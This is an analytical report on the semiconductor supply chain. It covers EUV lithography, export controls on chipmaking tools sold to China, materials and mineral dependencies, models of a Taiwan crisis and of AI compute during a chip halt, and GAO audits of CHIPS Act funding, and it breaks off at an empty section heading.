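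## Lithography machines, optics and materials

A fab in Arizona depends on Europe and Japan as much as a fab in Taiwan does. Every company that makes leading-edge chips buys its EUV lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that makes them. ASML gets the optics from one German supplier and develops the light source at its own unit in California. Fabs also need photoresist, wafers and masks, largely from Japan, and some metals, mainly from China.

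### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, a fourteenth of the 193 nm that the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use. No lamp produces it at the power a fab needs, so ASML makes it from molten tin. As ASML describes the process, a generator shoots tin droplets through a chamber at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A stronger pulse heats the disc to about 500,000 degrees, so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the resulting plasma gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.

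The laser comes from the German company Trumpf, which says its amplifier strengthens a weak pulse more than 10,000 times in five stages and delivers over 30 kilowatts on average. Only a few per cent of this power becomes usable EUV light. A curved mirror, called the collector, gathers the light and directs it into the scanner, the part of the machine that prints the wafer. Flying tin would soon ruin the collector, so a stream of gas converts the tin into gaseous compounds and carries them away. A collector now lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

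Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a near-vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Because an ordinary polished surface reflects almost none of it, Zeiss, the German optics company, coats its mirrors with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, roughly half a wavelength. Light that returns from one pair has travelled a full wavelength further than light from the pair above, so the weak reflections add up to a strong one.

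Even these mirrors lose about 30% of the light. In a standard machine, the light meets four mirrors that shape the beam, then the mask, then six mirrors that project the image. If 70% survives each reflection, the share that reaches the wafer is

0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%.

For the newest machines, Zeiss reduced the number of beam-shaping mirrors from four to three. By the same rough calculation, this raises the share to 2.8%, a gain of more than 40%.

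A DUV mask is a quartz plate that lets light through, while an EUV mask is a mirror with a light-absorbing pattern on top. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold and project it onto the photoresist. Each exposure covers up to 26 by 33 millimetres, and the scanner makes about 90 of them to fill a wafer, according to Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light*. In the usual type of resist, the developer then washes away the parts exposed to light.

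### The smallest feature a machine can print

ASML gives the smallest feature that a machine can print, the critical dimension (CD), as

CD = k₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength. NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

| Machine | λ | NA | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | Achieved |
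|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |

Immersion machines project the light through a layer of water, which allows an aperture above 1. Standard EUV machines achieve 13 nm, which corresponds to a k₁ of 13 × 0.33 / 13.5 ≈ 0.32. With the same k₁, a high-NA machine should print features of 7.9 nm. *High NA EUV lithography*, from the Belgian research centre imec, closely confirms this, reporting lines that repeat every 16 nm (8 nm of line and 8 nm of gap).

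A fab can get below these limits by splitting one pattern across several exposures. China's SMIC has used this method with immersion DUV machines to make chips at the 7 nm node. Each extra exposure takes time and must line up with the earlier ones, which raises costs and lowers yield.

High-NA machines have drawbacks for AI accelerators in particular. Their optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction, so an exposure covers only half the usual field, or 429 square millimetres. Large accelerator dies measure about 800 square millimetres, so a designer would have to join two exposures precisely or divide the die. The depth over which the image stays sharp also shrinks by a factor of (0.55 / 0.33)² ≈ 2.8. Intel installed the first high-NA machine, in Oregon, but TSMC said in 2025 that it could do without them for A14, the process that follows A16. American access to high-NA machines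 therefore matters less for accelerators over the next few years than access to the standard ones.

### How American research became a Dutch product

Researchers in Japan and the United States printed the first patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the 1980s. The Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories did much of the American work in the 1990s. When the government cut funding for this work, Intel, AMD and Motorola founded a consortium, EUV LLC, in 1997. It spent about $250 million to keep the laboratories' programme going, in return for early access to the technology.

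The chipmakers then needed a company that could turn laboratory equipment into a factory machine. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the lithography market, but members of Congress objected to sharing publicly funded research with them. The Department of Energy let ASML, a smaller rival, join in 1999 after it promised to do research and buy components in the United States. The largest remaining American maker, Silicon Valley Group, was struggling, and ASML bought it in 2001.

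ASML shipped a pre-production EUV machine in 2010, but its light source was far too weak for a fab. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to help pay for development and bought shares in ASML. The next year ASML acquired Cymer, the San Diego company that was developing the source. Fabs began mass production with EUV around 2019. The laboratories had proved that the physics worked, but no American company took on the following two decades of development, which carried most of the cost and risk.

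Much of the EUV machine still comes from the United States. Cymer develops the light source in San Diego, and the former Silicon Valley Group plant in Connecticut makes other modules. Neither ASML nor the United States can build the machine alone, because ASML needs its American plants and the United States needs ASML and Zeiss.

### American tools in foreign fabs

Applied Materials and Lam Research, both in California, are among the leading makers of machines that deposit thin films and etch them away. KLA, also in California, has more than half of the world market for machines that find defects and check measurements. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes in deposition and etching and dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with resist. Even so, every leading-edge fab in Taiwan and South Korea needs American tools to run.

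Washington used this dependence in 2020, when the Department of Commerce barred foreign fabs from using American tools or software to make chips for Huawei without a licence. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within months, although TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring American tools into their Chinese plants, and in 2025 the department decided to replace their open-ended permission with annual licences.

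The threat works best when an ally has to give up a Chinese customer. Cutting off TSMC or SK Hynix altogether would also stop the supply of Nvidia's accelerators, so the threat is hardly credible in a dispute over something else.

### Controls on machine sales to China

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. It also requires licences for immersion DUV machines, and blocks sales of the newest but still allows many sales of older ones. Japan has required licences since July 2023 for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. When BIS extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had controls of their own.

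Those controls are looser than the American ones, especially on servicing machines that Chinese fabs already own. Supporters of tighter rules want to close this gap, including the lobby group FDD Action in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Closing it would benefit American toolmakers, since they lose Chinese orders to foreign rivals under the present rules.

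The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April, gave allies 150 days to match American controls. The government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would claim jurisdiction over its machines, partly because they contain American components. The bill covered every immersion DUV machine and banned servicing at China's advanced fabs and at any plant owned by companies such as Huawei and SMIC. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China were exempt.

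A less noticed clause covered tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join the dies in a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It might affect Chinese AI chips sooner, because Chinese memory makers need these tools to produce more HBM, and Chinese-made HBM is the scarcest part of Huawei's accelerators.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. Third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion, so at that rate China's share would put more than €9 billion a year at stake, close to the $9 billion given in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The loss would probably be smaller, because AI demand has pushed ASML's sales to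 a record and other customers might buy some of the machines.

Japan has objected less openly, although the bill would also affect Nikon and Canon, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out. In 2024 some Japanese companies feared that Beijing would respond to tighter controls by withholding minerals that Japanese carmakers need.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes a softened MATCH Act. The softened version would still stop exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A report earlier that day had suggested the measure might slip to 2027, but by 9 December Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to *New export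 controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer with 30 years in lithography, objects that if ASML had to abandon its immersion machines in China, Chinese engineers could take over the servicing, copy the parts and collect operating data that ASML now keeps to itself. *Lithography War* estimates that China has 350 of these machines, and argues that continued sales also leave Chinese toolmakers without customers.

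The first half of the argument is plausible, though a servicing ban would at first reduce Chinese output, since scanners need frequent adjustment and spare parts. The second half is weaker. According to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026), China had begun producing its own immersion machines by July 2026, while ASML was still selling there. A fair test of the claim will be whether fabs that can still buy from ASML order the Chinese machines.

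### How close China is to its own EUV machine

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's machines needed about 250 watts to be fast enough for mass production. If printing speed rises in proportion to power, a scanner with the Chinese source would print about 6% as many wafers as one with a 250-watt source. ASML is working on a 1,000-watt source and sees a clear path to 1,500 watts, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

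A light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a complete prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of a fab using it in mass production.

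ASML took about nine years to get from its pre-production machine to mass production. China can go faster where it copies a known design or hires people who have worked on one, but it also has to replace Zeiss, Trumpf and hundreds of smaller suppliers. A Chinese scanner printing aligned layers on full wafers, day after day, in a working fab would be better evidence of progress than the power of a light source.

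### Materials from Japan, America and the Gulf

| Material | Use | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | Takes the pattern on the wafer | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) |
| EUV mask blanks | Mirrors that become masks | Hoya and AGC (Japan) |
| Silicon wafers | Base of the chip | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), about half; Taiwan, Germany, South Korea |
| Insulating film | Substrates under the chip | Ajinomoto (Japan) |
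| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
| Helium | Cooling wafers during processing | United States, Qatar |
| Gallium, germanium | Power chips, lasers, optical fibre | China |
| Rare earths | Magnets in machines, polishing powders | China |

Photoresist, for example, is worth little money but is hard to replace. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon from a DUV machine, so the same dose of light contains a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, random variation in where they land can leave a line broken or two lines touching. Resist makers adjust their recipes with each fab, often over years, to keep these defects rare. A fab that changed supplier would have to repeat much of this work and would lose yield in the meantime.

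The supply of EUV mask blanks is at least as concentrated, with two Japanese suppliers. The blanks must meet strict limits on defects because a flaw in the mirror layers can appear on every chip the mask prints. Wafers are easier to get outside Japan. Taiwan's GlobalWafers, for example, opened a plant in Texas in 2025 with help from the CHIPS Act.

Japan is an ally and earns money from these exports, so an earthquake or a factory fire is more likely to cause a shortage than a deliberate cut. Deliberate cuts are still possible between friendly countries, as in 2019, when Japan tightened controls on photoresist sales to South Korea during a political dispute.

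Foreign wafer makers depend on the United States for high-purity quartz. They melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the quartz would get into the silicon. Most of the world's sufficiently pure quartz comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. This gives the US government some leverage, but also means a local disaster could affect wafer makers everywhere. American fabs have a more secure supply of helium, which producers separate from natural gas, than Asian fabs that import it from the Gulf.

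### Minerals that China controls

China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, more than half of its refined germanium and about 90% of its refined rare earths. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

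In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of advanced chips. The United States makes a very similar claim over foreign machines with American parts. China paused its rules a month later, and in November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months (Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*).

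A new Chinese export ban would probably affect AI accelerators only indirectly. Accelerators consist mainly of silicon, and fabs use gallium and germanium in small quantities that they can stockpile. The two metals matter more for equipment around the chips, such as power supplies and optical links. Rare earth magnets move the wafers inside lithography machines. Other countries could resume recovering gallium from aluminium refining, which they stopped mainly because Chinese gallium was cheaper, but new plants would take years to build. Until then, Beijing can suspend its ban for short periods and reopen the issue each time Washington considers tighter chip controls.

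### American light sources and lithography start-ups

Two American start-ups want to change how fabs make chips' finest patterns. xLight, whose chairman is the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, was raising $350 million in June 2026, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026). The company plans to replace the tin plasma with a free-electron laser, in which an accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and magnets make them swerve, so that they emit light. One accelerator could supply many scanners, with no tin to damage the mirrors, but a fault in it could stop them all.

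The physics is sound, since a research laser in Hamburg produced light close to 13.5 nm about twenty years ago. xLight still has to demonstrate a source that delivers enough power for months without interruption and works with a commercial scanner. The company hopes to print its first wafers in 2028 and is seeking an agreement with ASML, as Liang (2026) reports in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*. Success would therefore leave the United States as dependent on ASML and Zeiss as before. Trumpf would be the main supplier to lose business, since Cymer's tin source is already largely American.

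Substrate, a San Francisco company, has the more ambitious aim of building whole lithography machines that use X-rays and running its own fabs with them. In October 2025 it published images of printed features about 12 nm wide, comparable to what ASML's standard EUV machines achieve. Printing small features on a test sample is an early step, which EUV researchers also reached long before ASML had a product. Substrate has not published how many wafers its machine prints in an hour, how precisely successive layers line up, or how many defects it leaves, all of which a chipmaker would need to know before placing an order.

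## What past shortages and models of a Taiwan crisis show

Since 2019, political disputes, a hurricane and a war have interrupted supplies that chipmakers or their customers need. Leading-edge fabs kept running by using stockpiles, changing suppliers or outbidding other buyers. Carmakers, which keep few chips in stock, had to stop production lines.

### Shortages of materials

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (an etching and cleaning chemical) and a film for displays. A licence could take 90 days, but Japan approved the first photoresist shipment about five weeks after the rule began. The rule stayed in force until March 2023. Samsung and SK Hynix used their stocks, bought some photoresist through Belgium and turned to Korean producers of hydrogen fluoride. Neither company reported a halt in production.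 Korean firms took over much of the hydrogen fluoride supply, but Japan remained the main source of EUV photoresist, which is harder to copy.

Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the centre of high-purity quartz mining in North Carolina, in late September 2024. Both mining companies stopped work, and the larger one, Sibelco, restarted after about two weeks. Their customers had enough quartz in stock to last through the stoppage. Two weeks is too short to show how wafer makers would manage if the mines closed for a year.

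China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for 11 months from December 2024. Prices outside China rose sharply, and traders brought in some metal through third countries, such as antimony from Thailand and Mexico. No American chipmaker reported a stoppage. Rare earth magnets caused more trouble. China began requiring export licences for them in April 2025, and in May Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

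### Why carmakers suffered most

The chip shortage of 2020–2022 began when carmakers misjudged demand and cancelled chip orders in spring 2020. Makers of laptops and other electronics took up the freed capacity, so the fabs were full when car sales recovered. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese plant reduced capacity in early 2021. Carmakers worldwide built about 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year, and one estimate puts the loss to the American economy at $240 billion, about 1% of GDP. The Bureau of Industry and Security also links the disruptions to price spikes for household appliances and medical devices.

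Carmakers adapted by giving scarce chips to their most profitable models, leaving out some features, and signing contracts directly with chipmakers. The shortage eased in 2022 partly because demand for consumer electronics fell; new fabs would have taken too long to build.

A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands, caused a similar problem in 2025. Nexperia makes simple chips that cost a few cents each. After the Dutch government took control of the company's main decisions at the end of September, China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of its products. Within four weeks Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico. China began granting exemptions in November, and Honda restarted the factory that month.

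Most of the blocked chips came from wafers made in Europe, but European fabs did not protect European carmakers because the chips were packaged in China. TSMC's Arizona wafers have the same weakness as long as they depend on packaging in Taiwan.

### Helium and gas during the Iran war

The Iran war of 2026 tested Taiwan's helium supply. In March, Iranian attacks damaged Qatar's gas plants, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped shipments. Qatar had produced about 30% of the world's helium. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium imports in 2025 at 86%, based on customs records. Taiwan had become more dependent on Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of rare-gas imports, which are mostly helium, at 46% four years earlier.

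In March, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported that helium shortages would begin to hurt within weeks. TVBS News reported that members of Taiwan's chip industry association faced shortages by the third week of the war. But TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found still no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production ten weeks into the disruption.

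Spot prices more than doubled, but chipmakers could pay more than other users because helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip. They use about a quarter of the world's helium, so the 70% of supply that remained was nearly three times what they needed (Petroni and Orru, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*). Underground stores also held more than the chip industry uses in a year. TSMC had safety stocks (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC reports 58% jump in profit*). Simorre reports that TSMC had also expanded its recycling after earlier shortages, which can recover 80% to 90% of the gas. By July the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

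Some people in the industry told Simorre in April that cheaper chips might run short if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter. The disruption did last into the fourth quarter, and Qatar's state energy company was still excusing itself from contracts on 29 October (Gnana, 2026, *QatarEnergy turns to US LNG with Woodside deal*). Yet a chemist interviewed in November for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plant closures. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

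The war also disrupted the fuel supply for Taiwan's electricity. Liquefied natural gas provided nearly half of the island's power in 2025, and Qatar supplied a third of that gas. Taiwan's state importer replaced the lost cargoes with gas from the United States and Australia, some of it originally meant for Japan and South Korea. In April the government expected the importer's extra costs for oil and gas to reach about $6.5 billion by midsummer. The state absorbed most of the increase, so chipmakers bore little of it. Taiwan has since sought closer ties with American suppliers, and in October it was negotiating to buy gas from the Alaska LNG project and invest $4.4 billion in it, according to Gulf Times' *Taiwan cites progress on Alaska LNG* (2026).

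These remedies would fail in a blockade of Taiwan. Taiwan could outbid Japan for a cargo of natural gas, but the ship would still have to reach port, and the island stores only enough gas for about 11 days of normal use. Chip buyers would be worse off than helium buyers, because no large reserve of accelerators exists and no other foundry could replace TSMC's output within a year.

Earthquakes have stopped Taiwan's fabs too, but only briefly. In *Taiwan—The Silicon Island*, Jones and Krulikowski (2024) count 96 catastrophic earthquakes since 1900, including one in 1999 that caused $10 billion of damage. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours. Its engineers had power, spare parts and open ports, which they might lack in a war.

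### What a blockade or war might cost

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics published a model of five possible futures for Taiwan, which Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted. The model combines the effects of lost chip supplies, lost trade and a shock to financial markets. The table gives the main assumptions for a blockade and a war, followed by the estimated first-year change in GDP.

| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
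|---|---|---|
| Duration (assumed) | One year | One year |
| Output of advanced electronics (assumed) | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of cars and other goods with older chips (assumed) | −30% | −65% outside China |
| US–China trade (assumed) | Tariffs of 50% | None |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| Chinese GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwanese GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |

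Bloomberg estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion. Its January 2024 estimate was about $10 trillion, according to USIP's *Costly Conflict*. Both figures come from the same organisation and similar methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The economic damage from a war would depend heavily on how factories respond to missing chips. Bloomberg assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in proportion to the chip supply. Honda's experience in Mexico suggests that the damage could be worse, since one missing part can stop a whole line. Bloomberg estimates that the war would cost more than 15% of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely. But in 2021 carmakers put their chips in their most valuable cars, so revenue fell less than output. Governments could ration chips in a similar way.

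How long a crisis would last is also uncertain. Bloomberg assumed a year for simplicity, although it considers a war of a few months plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a study with the German Marshall Fund, includes a milder case where China tries to control access to Taiwan's ports for several weeks and American warships escort merchant ships through. A year-long model is a poor guide to such a crisis. Stockpiled chips might last for part of it, but a fab that had lost power or materials could need months to restart.

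Other omissions could make Bloomberg's totals too low. The model leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports, and Bloomberg warns that a collapse in AI investment could deepen the losses. The model also assumes that neither side attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons.

In 2023, staff at the US International Trade Commission estimated that a major disruption of trade with Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips for American buyers by 59% and increase domestic output by at most 5%, according to a summary by ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. The 59% is an average across many kinds of logic chips, including older ones that other countries also make. Buyers of accelerators would face a much larger increase, or find none for sale.

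Simulations of this kind cannot establish how likely a war is. Bloomberg considers war and a full blockade improbable, and a further rise in tension, which would cost the world 0.2% of GDP, the most likely of its five scenarios. These are its analysts' judgements, not results from the model. The likelihood of war greatly affects how much to spend on protection. If the chance of war is 1% a year, the expected loss is about $106 billion a year, and if it is 5%, the loss is $530 billion. Past data cannot confirm the model's estimates either, because no comparable event has occurred.

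### A year without new AI chips

Accelerators that are already in data centres would keep running if Taiwan's output stopped. AI companies would lose the growth they had expected. If installed compute normally doubles every d months, then after t months without new chips the share of the expected total that exists is

2^(−t/d).

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the world's AI compute doubles every seven months. A one-year halt in growth would therefore leave the world with 2^(−12/7) ≈ 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had, compared with 74% after a three-month halt and 9% after a two-year halt. If the one-year halt began at the end of 2026, the world would still have the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents projected for that date at the end of 2027, instead of about 165 million.

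That assumes growth would otherwise have continued at its pace since 2022, which shortages of memory and packaging make doubtful. The world will have added about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If it added 70% more in 2027, in line with Nvidia's expected revenue growth, the total would reach about 110 million, and a year-long halt would leave the world with 46% of that. If the total instead doubled every ten months, the share would be 44%.

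The 30% would fall to 29% if 5% of existing chips failed during the year and nobody could replace them. It would rise to 37% if Samsung, Intel and Chinese fabs still delivered a tenth of the expected new compute.

Users would keep the models they already had, but developers would have to choose between serving more customers and training new models. Even if growth resumed at its old rate after a year-long crisis, installed compute would stay a year behind its earlier path until chipmakers expanded output faster than before.

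A year-long halt would help China catch up in compute only modestly. Suppose the United States has 40 million H100-equivalents and China has 5 million, a ratio within the range of recent estimates. If only Huawei kept producing, at its 2026 rate of 0.88 million a year, the American advantage would fall from 8 times to 6.8 times after one year. A longer halt would matter more, especially if Chinese output grew. To keep producing during a war, Huawei would also need continued supplies of memory and materials.

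### Do Taiwan's chips deter an attack?

In 2001 the journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that Taiwan has a "silicon shield". The idea is that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan, and the United States would defend it, because both countries' economies need Taiwanese chips.

China depends on Taiwan for chips. Jones and Krulikowski report that mainland China and Hong Kong took 58% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2022, and the blockade Bloomberg modeled would reduce China's GDP by a larger percentage than US GDP. According to The Columbian, Bloomberg's analysts argued in 2024 that costs this large give every side a strong incentive to avoid a crisis.

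But high costs do not always deter leaders. Rhodium Group points out that Xi Jinping might misjudge the costs, or decide that inaction would be worse for him, particularly if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the main market for its gas.

The long peace is also poor evidence that the shield works. The peace began decades before TSMC existed, and American military power is an obvious alternative explanation. Chips are only part of what China would lose, since a war would end its trade with the United States even if every Taiwanese fab had moved abroad. American export controls weaken the shield further. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best accelerators that TSMC makes, so destroying its most advanced fabs would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones.

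Critics of TSMC's expansion in Arizona fear that the United States will have less reason to defend Taiwan once it can make its own chips. That could happen, but the Arizona fabs are still too few, and too dependent on Taiwan, to make much difference. American dependence on Taiwan's chips has not produced a firm commitment to defend the island either. Donald Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence, even though the United States relied on TSMC for almost all its advanced chips at the time.

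Dependence on Taiwanese chips can even discourage American intervention. If a blockade cut off the supply of accelerators, an American president might press Taiwan to accept Chinese terms so shipments could resume. Fabs and packaging plants in Arizona would give the president less reason to do this. Whether the plants make Taiwan safer therefore depends on how much the United States values the island for other reasons, such as its alliances and military position in the western Pacific.

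## Government audits of the CHIPS Act

By April 2026 the Department of Commerce had paid companies $13.1 billion in direct funding under the CHIPS Act, about 42% of what it had awarded. Intel received 60% of that money, and it no longer has to meet any construction milestones in return. The figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audited the programme in December 2025 and again in August 2026.

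### How much money the law provides

Congress later reserved $3.5 billion of the $39 billion in incentives for Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the military and intelligence agencies with leading-edge chips. The other $35.5 billion pays for direct funding and the cost of backing loans. By 15 July 2026 Commerce had awarded $31.7 billion in direct funding to 49 projects at 24 companies and lent $6.8 billion to three of the companies.

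Four companies received 84% of the money that Commerce had awarded by July 2025, according to the first audit by GAO:

| Company | Projects | Direct funding | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 6 | $7.87 billion | None |
| TSMC | 3 | $6.57 billion | $5 billion |
| Micron | 5 | $6.44 billion | None |
| Samsung | 4 | $4.75 billion | None |
| Texas Instruments | 3 | $1.61 billion | None |
| GlobalFoundries | 3 | $1.59 billion | None |
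| SK Hynix | 1 | $0.46 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 12 others | 15 | $1.67 billion | None |

For most of these companies, the investment tax credit is probably worth more than the award. The median award covers 14.2% of a project's expected capital cost. The credit covers 35% of qualifying spending on buildings and equipment that enter service after 2025, and 25% for those that entered service earlier. If all the spending on a $10 billion fab qualified for the 35% credit, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for a median award.

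Commerce considered the expected credit when it set the size of each award. But it had made most of the awards by January 2025, and Congress raised the credit later that year. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced. Many companies will therefore get more public money than Commerce planned.

The credit is open only to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and Congress had not extended it as of late November. 박 (2026) reports in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* that Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on 19 November to extend it by five years. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose chairman and senior Democrat had called for an extension in August, according to Leddy in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. An earlier bill would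 also open the credit to makers of chip materials.

xLight's chairman, Pat Gelsinger, wants Congress to extend the credit to 2032. He argues that a company needs years to choose a site, get permits and build, so a long-lasting credit attracts more investment than a high rate for a short time. xLight itself has received CHIPS Act research money. On the other side, Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls the credit a subsidy for data centres and urges Congress to let it expire. The credit goes to factories for chips and chipmaking equipment, so data centre owners would benefit mainly through cheaper or more plentiful chips.

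### From application to payment

Companies applied under two notices that Commerce published in 2023, one for chip plants and large suppliers and one for smaller suppliers. Officials judged applications on six criteria and gave most weight to economic and national security. If they thought an award reasonably likely, they signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, which did not guarantee any money. They then examined the proposal in detail (due diligence) and negotiated the final contract. The first 40 projects came from 103 applications.

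The Commerce Department signed its first preliminary terms in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the CHIPS Act became law. It announced final awards for 18 of the first 19 companies between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In June 2026, twelve companies with preliminary terms were still waiting for final awards. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had received theirs by mid-July. The largest sum still pending was $750 million for Wolfspeed, which makes power chips.

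A final award is a promise to pay in stages. Each project has its own milestones, such as finishing a building, installing machines or reaching a minimum level of production, and the company has to prove that it has met one before Commerce pays. The contracts use three kinds of date:

- The anticipated date is when the company expects to reach a milestone. Missing it costs nothing.
- The due date is the last day on which the company can reach the milestone and still receive the payment attached to it.
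- The clawback date applies to the whole project. If the company has not finished by then, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid.

Suppose a company expects to install its machines by March 2027 and the due date is December 2027. If it finishes in November, it is eight months behind its own schedule but still collects the full payment.

Commerce also required profit sharing for 27 of the first 40 projects, under which the company must hand over part of any profit above an agreed threshold. Companies otherwise have a reason to forecast low profits, because a project that looks unprofitable seems to need a larger award. According to GAO, Commerce mainly wanted honest forecasts and did not aim to make money from the arrangement.

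### What GAO found in August 2026

GAO reports three totals for direct funding. Commerce had awarded $31.2 billion by April 2026, and the 42% figure uses this total because the payment figures are from the same date. The $31.7 billion total includes awards made by 15 July. GAO's summary page gives $31.5 billion without a separate date.

The 42% overstates the construction programme's progress, because Intel's $7.865 billion came largely from a change to its contract, described below. Without Intel, Commerce had paid about $5.2 billion out of $23.3 billion, or 22%. Nearly all of that was for milestones. Another $32 million went to one company to adapt a chip design to a different process or fab, and $11 million went to training and other workforce programmes.

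Eleven companies had completed 24 milestones by April, about half of them on or before the anticipated date. Four of the 24 had no due date, according to a footnote in the audit, and the other 20 were completed by theirs. Another 125 milestones were still in progress. Nine of these were past their anticipated dates, but none had reached its due date.

Commerce and a company can also agree to change due dates. One company, which GAO does not name, postponed all three kinds of date on two projects this way, and both will now finish two years later than first planned. The company said it wanted to add a third project elsewhere that it could bring into production sooner. That may well justify the delay, but the record of met deadlines does not show whether it does.

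A project that meets every deadline may still do little for the security of supply. In June 2025 Commerce certified a leading-edge fab in Arizona as complete, while accelerator wafers made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Reaching a minimum production milestone does not show who will buy the chips, whether the plant can compete on cost, or where it would get photoresist and HBM in a crisis. Commerce estimates that the projects will raise the American share of leading-edge logic manufacturing from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030. GAO repeats this estimate, but counting milestones does not test it. A more useful measure would be the number of finished accelerators the United States could make in a year without parts or services from Taiwan.

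### Renegotiation under Trump

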